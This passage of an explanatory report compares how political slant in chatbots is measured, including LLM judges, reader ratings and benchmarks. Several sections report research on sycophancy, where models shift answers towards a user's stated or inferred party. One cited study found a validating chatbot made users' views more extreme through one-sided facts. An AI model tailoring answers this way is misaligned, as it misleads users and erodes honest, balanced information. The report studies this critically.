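In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall also objects that a model may not recognise biases it acquired in training, and that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade their own products. The second objection would hold even if the grades were accurate. He finds that language models' grades of slant often differ from readers' perceptions of it, but gives no figure for how often. Anthropic's comparison shows only whether different judges apply its test in the same way.

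LLM judges can mislabel political slant, as research on news articles shows. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 by having it label articles as left, right, centre or uncertain. In one collection, it labelled about 60% of the left-leaning articles as centrist, a mistake it made less often with right-leaning ones. It also labelled about 70% of the articles it had written itself as centrist, compared with around 15% under two other methods. If newer models also tend to label their own writing as centrist, a company that uses its own model as the judge could underestimate slant.

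More recent models made a different error. When Sakhawat and colleagues gave their 26 models about 1,000 articles, the models often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. These two studies suggest that a judge can place the centre too far left or too far right. But they used labels from news-rating organisations or existing datasets as the standard, so they do not show how ordinary readers would have rated the articles. In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) did ask people, and found that their perceptions of bias differed from automatic scores.

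LLM judges do much better on narrow questions about what an answer contains than on predicting whether readers will see it as slanted. In the Post's test, an OpenAI model agreed with a reporter's labels in 98% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol later matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels. Those labels depend on whether an answer contains a left-leaning or right-leaning argument, which a judge can check in the text. Predicting whether a Republican or Democrat would see the answer as slanted also requires knowing about the reader.

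Even judgements about content become harder with longer answers. In the replication, Claude Fable 5 agreed with about 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial labels. Most disagreements were over answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. The high agreement on 30-word answers therefore may not hold in normal conversations.

### Comparing the companies across measures

The table compares reader perceptions with three kinds of test. The approval gap is how much more the liberal side approved of an answer than the conservative side did, on a scale from 0 to 1. A dash marks a missing figure.

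| Company | Readers' perception, May 2025 | Approval gap, published May 2026 | Even-handedness, Anthropic, November 2025 | Same benchmark, Phan and colleagues, May 2026 | Only left-leaning arguments, Schaul, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strongest left slant | 0.12 (GPT-5.4) | 89% (GPT-5) | 90% (GPT-5.5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Google | Near neutral | 0.07 (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
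| Anthropic | Moderate left slant | 0.06 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | – | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| xAI | Second-strongest left slant | 0.01 (Grok 4.1 Non-reasoning) | 96% (Grok 4) | 53% (Grok 4.3) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| DeepSeek | Near neutral | – | – | 82% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 70% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Meta | Moderate left slant | 0.10 (Llama Maverick) | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | – | – |

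Most measures that can show the direction of slant show a lean to the left. Readers and the Post's reporter judged most models to lean left, and the questionnaires gave the same result. In PARETO, approval was clearly higher on the liberal side for four of the five models, with almost no gap for Grok. Because these results agree, the lean is unlikely to be an artefact of one method. But the evidence is not fully independent, because the Post reused the questions and most of the prompt from the 2025 reader study.

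Readers and the Post also agree that Gemini is closest to neutral, although they assessed different versions of it. The other measures support this less clearly. Gemini's approval gap is about the same as Claude's, and its lead over OpenAI on Anthropic's benchmark almost disappeared between November 2025 and May 2026. Gemini seems to stand out mainly because its default answers usually include both sides.

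In late summer 2025, readers placed Grok furthest to the left, but a few months later Anthropic scored Grok 4 at 96% for even-handedness. These results differ for at least two reasons. The tests were done months apart, possibly on different versions of Grok, and they measured different things. Readers judged the position Grok took by default, while Anthropic tested whether it helped equally with opposing requests, so both results could be right even for the same version.

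Grok itself also seems to have changed. Its score on Anthropic's benchmark fell from 96% for Grok 4 to 53% for Grok 4.3. The second test may have used a different set-up, but Google's score fell by only six points and OpenAI's rose by one, so a general change in grading is unlikely to explain Grok's drop. Phan and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because they tested two versions with the same questions and judge. Grok 4.1 Fast had the most consistent rhetoric of the commercial models, at 47%, while Grok 4.3 had the least, at 25%.

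DeepSeek's result is harder to explain. Readers in May 2025 saw its answers as close to neutral on average, while a year later the Post found that 70% of V4 Pro's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Both the model and the method had changed. The 30-word limit may have made V4 Pro look more one-sided, as it did GPT-5.5, but the replication did not include DeepSeek.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by applying the Post's coding to the DeepSeek answers that people read in 2025. If most of those answers also contained only left-leaning arguments, the method would explain much of the difference. If most gave both sides, a change in the model or the shorter answers would be the more likely explanation. Researchers could then test which it was by asking readers to rate V4 Pro answers of the original length.

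## Answers that change with the person asking

Blind raters all read the same default answers, but regular users may see a different slant in their own chats. Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to shift answers towards what the user seems to want to hear, and earlier research cited by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggests that training on human feedback can make it worse. Some chatbots also keep a memory of past conversations, which could affect their answers.

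### Telling the model who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses to political questionnaires from six models in April 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. In the main experiment, they varied only what the asker said about themselves. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another introduced the asker as a progressive Democrat, and the default version had no introduction.

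Most of the questions came from Pew surveys, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. They measured how far a model's answers would have to move along the list of options to match each party's. For example, if 60% of Democrats chose the first option and 40% the second, a model that chose the first would be 0.4 steps from them. The table shows how often the models were closer to Democrats on the 500 questions that most divided the parties.

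| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models leaned left by default, on these questions and on two political quizzes. The conservative label cut the share of Democrat-aligned answers by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and put every model closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six crossed to the right of centre, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed left of centre.

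The progressive label added only 10 to 17 points. Measured by distance, the models moved 8.0 times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. That ratio is unstable because the progressive label's effect was close to zero, and the effect disappeared when Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs. The finding that one effect was large and the other very small is much more reliable than the exact ratio.

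Some of the effect may come from the wording, because a model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative Republican's view rather than a description of the asker. The researchers accept that this probably contributed. They also tried a version in which the asker was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which is harder to misread in this way. Answers still shifted to the right, though by less, so the models do seem to have adapted to the asker.

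### An imagined auditor or a ceiling

Törnberg and Schimmel think the progressive label changed little because the models already answered as if someone left-leaning were asking. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker of an unlabelled question, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format. Asked to guess which answer the asker wanted on the 30 most partisan questions, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time by default, 87% with the progressive label and 19% with the conservative label. Introducing the asker as a university researcher barely changed the models' own answers, as one would expect if they were already answering as if to a researcher.

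Other results from the same study count against this reading. When the models rated the default asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly the centre. The models may have expected a Democratic answer because they judged it correct, rather than because they judged the asker to be a Democrat.

A more direct test introduced the asker as someone other than an auditor. If adapting to an imagined left-leaning auditor accounted for most of the default lean, the lean should shrink a lot when the asker is "an ordinary American answering a survey". On the 30 questions, that introduction moved answers away from the Democrats by 0.035 on the study's distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. A retiree had about the same effect as the ordinary American, and a student had none. This test suggests that adapting to an imagined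 auditor explains at most a little of the default lean.

A simpler explanation for the uneven effect is that there is less room to move left. A model that already sides with Democrats on about 73% of the questions can move left on only the other 27%, but right on all 73%. By the midpoints of the published ranges, each label changed more than half of the answers it could have. The distance measure has a similar limit, because a model gives one answer while Democrats are spread over several, so its distance from them can't fall to zero.

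Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80) and least for the progressive (−0.79). They acknowledge that a ceiling effect would produce both correlations, and use them to reject the idea that models resist conservative cues. But with six models, the margin of error for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about zero to 0.98. Each shift is also measured from the default score, so that score enters the calculation twice. If the conservative label brought every model to roughly the same place, those that started further left would have moved further whatever the cause.

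Open-ended answers give models more room to shift in either direction. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on short news items containing evidence for both the left and the right. When the prompt described the user's political group but gave no opinion, all 13 models shifted towards the group's presumed views. On a scale from −10 to +10, the two most responsive models moved by up to 9.0 points for right-leaning users and 7.0 for left-leaning ones. The large shift for left-leaning users suggests that the near-zero effect of left-leaning labels in the questionnaires was partly due to the questionnaire format. The shifts may be larger than in ordinary use, because the prompt told the model that it was writing for the user it described.

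Fu and colleagues also tested what happened when users gave an opinion. LLM judges found that the share of answers leaving out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% with no information about the user to 20% with a group label and 28% with an opinion. Answers shaped only by a label may therefore look more balanced than those shaped by an opinion, and their slant may be harder to recognise. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, answers from two of the models still moved almost seven points to the right, against the view the user had just expressed.

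### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

Most users don't tell a chatbot which party they support, so the model has to rely on other information it has about them. Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The test ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections. The published results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change.

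Participants installed a browser extension that put the same kinds of question to ChatGPT through their own accounts. Some were requests for voting advice, and others were about the candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs or local election news, such as a Trump rally in Port Huron. The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no information about which setting had produced it.

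To allow for ChatGPT's ordinary variation, the researchers subtracted the typical difference between two answers from the same setting. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. It was twice as large for local news.

With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Answers to Democrats moved 0.11 towards their party and answers to Republicans moved 0.08 towards theirs, though the Republican shift could be due to chance. Answers with memory were at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time.

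ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. One went to a Democrat in Michigan who had named protecting democracy as their top priority. Judges rated that answer −3, compared with 0 when memory was off. Memory's influence was mostly subtler. Turning it on did not make ChatGPT's sources lean further in either direction or change its tone towards the candidates, so the researchers think the answers differed in what they emphasised. With memory on, the share of answers to Democrats that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48%.

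CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a repeat of the study with 167 users about a week after the vote. Answers shifted towards the user's party by 0.08 standard deviations, which on its own could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but is close to the earlier result. ChatGPT now named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers when asked whom the user should have voted for, mostly Democrats. It did so equally often with memory on and off, so personalisation does not explain the change. The questions were now in the past tense, which may have mattered as much as the election being over.

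### Why the label had a larger effect

An explicit conservative label clearly had a larger effect than memory. The label moved models from one side of the partisan divide to the other, while memory moved the answers Republicans received by less than a tenth of a point out of seven. The label experiments and the Princeton audit used different scales, so the size of the difference can't be calculated meaningfully.

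The most likely reason is that memory carries a weaker signal. Before the election, when participants asked ChatGPT what it knew about them, it reported past conversations about politics, elections or government for only 41%. If the whole shift came from those users, the answers they received would have moved by about 0.24 standard deviations, which is still modest.

ChatGPT doesn't necessarily store the political opinions users express. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up new ChatGPT-4o accounts and tried to give them the views of a typical Democrat or Republican. Repeating the same statements up to ten times left nothing in memory. The researchers had to discuss the issues at length, and even 11 messages in favour of gun rights weren't stored at first. Once the views were in memory, answers to other questions reflected them, with more about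 the economy for the Republican and more about democracy for the Democrat. The study was small and the researchers interpreted the answers themselves, but it suggests that memory can visibly affect answers when its political content is clear.

The products people use also differ from the models researchers test. Törnberg and Schimmel queried the models directly, with no system prompt, and made them choose an option. People who use the ChatGPT app get a system prompt, web search and OpenAI's election safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers when researchers queried it directly and demanded a name, but the ChatGPT app initially declined the same request.

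The Princeton figures may also understate how much answers vary between users in ordinary use. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location, and the comparison doesn't capture any effect of those. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves, while people's own wording often reveals their views. Some users state their politics outright. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who told ChatGPT that he usually voted Republican, but not for candidates aligned with Donald Trump's movement. When they reached immigration, he said he was "left on that issue". His chat was closer to the experiments with labels than to the audit.

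### What users would see in their own chats

These findings suggest that people may see less slant in their own chats than blind raters see in default answers. The chatbot's answers may shift towards the user's views, and PARETO's fairness ratings suggest that people are also less likely to object to a slant they share.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about perception. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants discussed subjects such as gun rights and abortion with a chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs, one instructed to challenge them, or one given neither instruction. People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, even though the validating chatbot made their attitudes more extreme, mainly by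 presenting one-sided facts. The experiment tested reactions to strong, deliberately prompted sycophancy, so it does not show how much sycophancy people usually encounter.

The prediction is clearer for Republicans than for Democrats. If default answers lean left, a shift to the right makes them both more neutral and more agreeable to a Republican. In the Princeton audit, one Ohio Republican's answer about the Senate race went from −1.5 to 0 when memory was on. A Democrat's answers would move further left. Democrats might like those answers better, but they could also notice more slant, since they often recognised a left slant in answers from their own side in the blind ratings.

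For most users the difference would probably be small. In the Princeton audit, answers to a repeated set of news questions averaged −0.93, almost a full point towards the Democrats. The largest shift for Republicans, 0.31 standard deviations on local news, is only about a quarter of a point, so a typical Republican would still get answers that the judges placed on the left. Knowing the chatbot's name could also cancel out the benefit for a user who has heard that ChatGPT is liberal.

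No published study appears to have tested the prediction by asking people to rate the slant of their own conversations. The closest is *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), in which 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then had that model and Claude Sonnet 4 explain policies on ten political topics, with and without each student's chat history, and the students rated how similar each explanation was to their own views.

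Chat history alone made no clear difference to the ratings. But where a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher on the four-point scale than where it could infer nothing. This fits the Princeton result, since in both cases personalisation mattered more when the model had political information about the user. Students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs, but they never compared two written without their history, so ordinary variation may account for much of that.

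Similarity to one's own views is not the same as perceived slant, and the students rated new explanations instead of their actual chats. The Princeton design could address both limits with little extra work, because participants already read every answer before sharing it. Researchers could ask them to rate each answer's slant without saying whether memory was on, then show the same text to strangers from both parties. Comparing a participant's ratings with memory on and off would show how much personalisation changes perceived slant. Comparing them with ratings by strangers from the same party would show whether people judge their own chatbot more leniently than someone else's.
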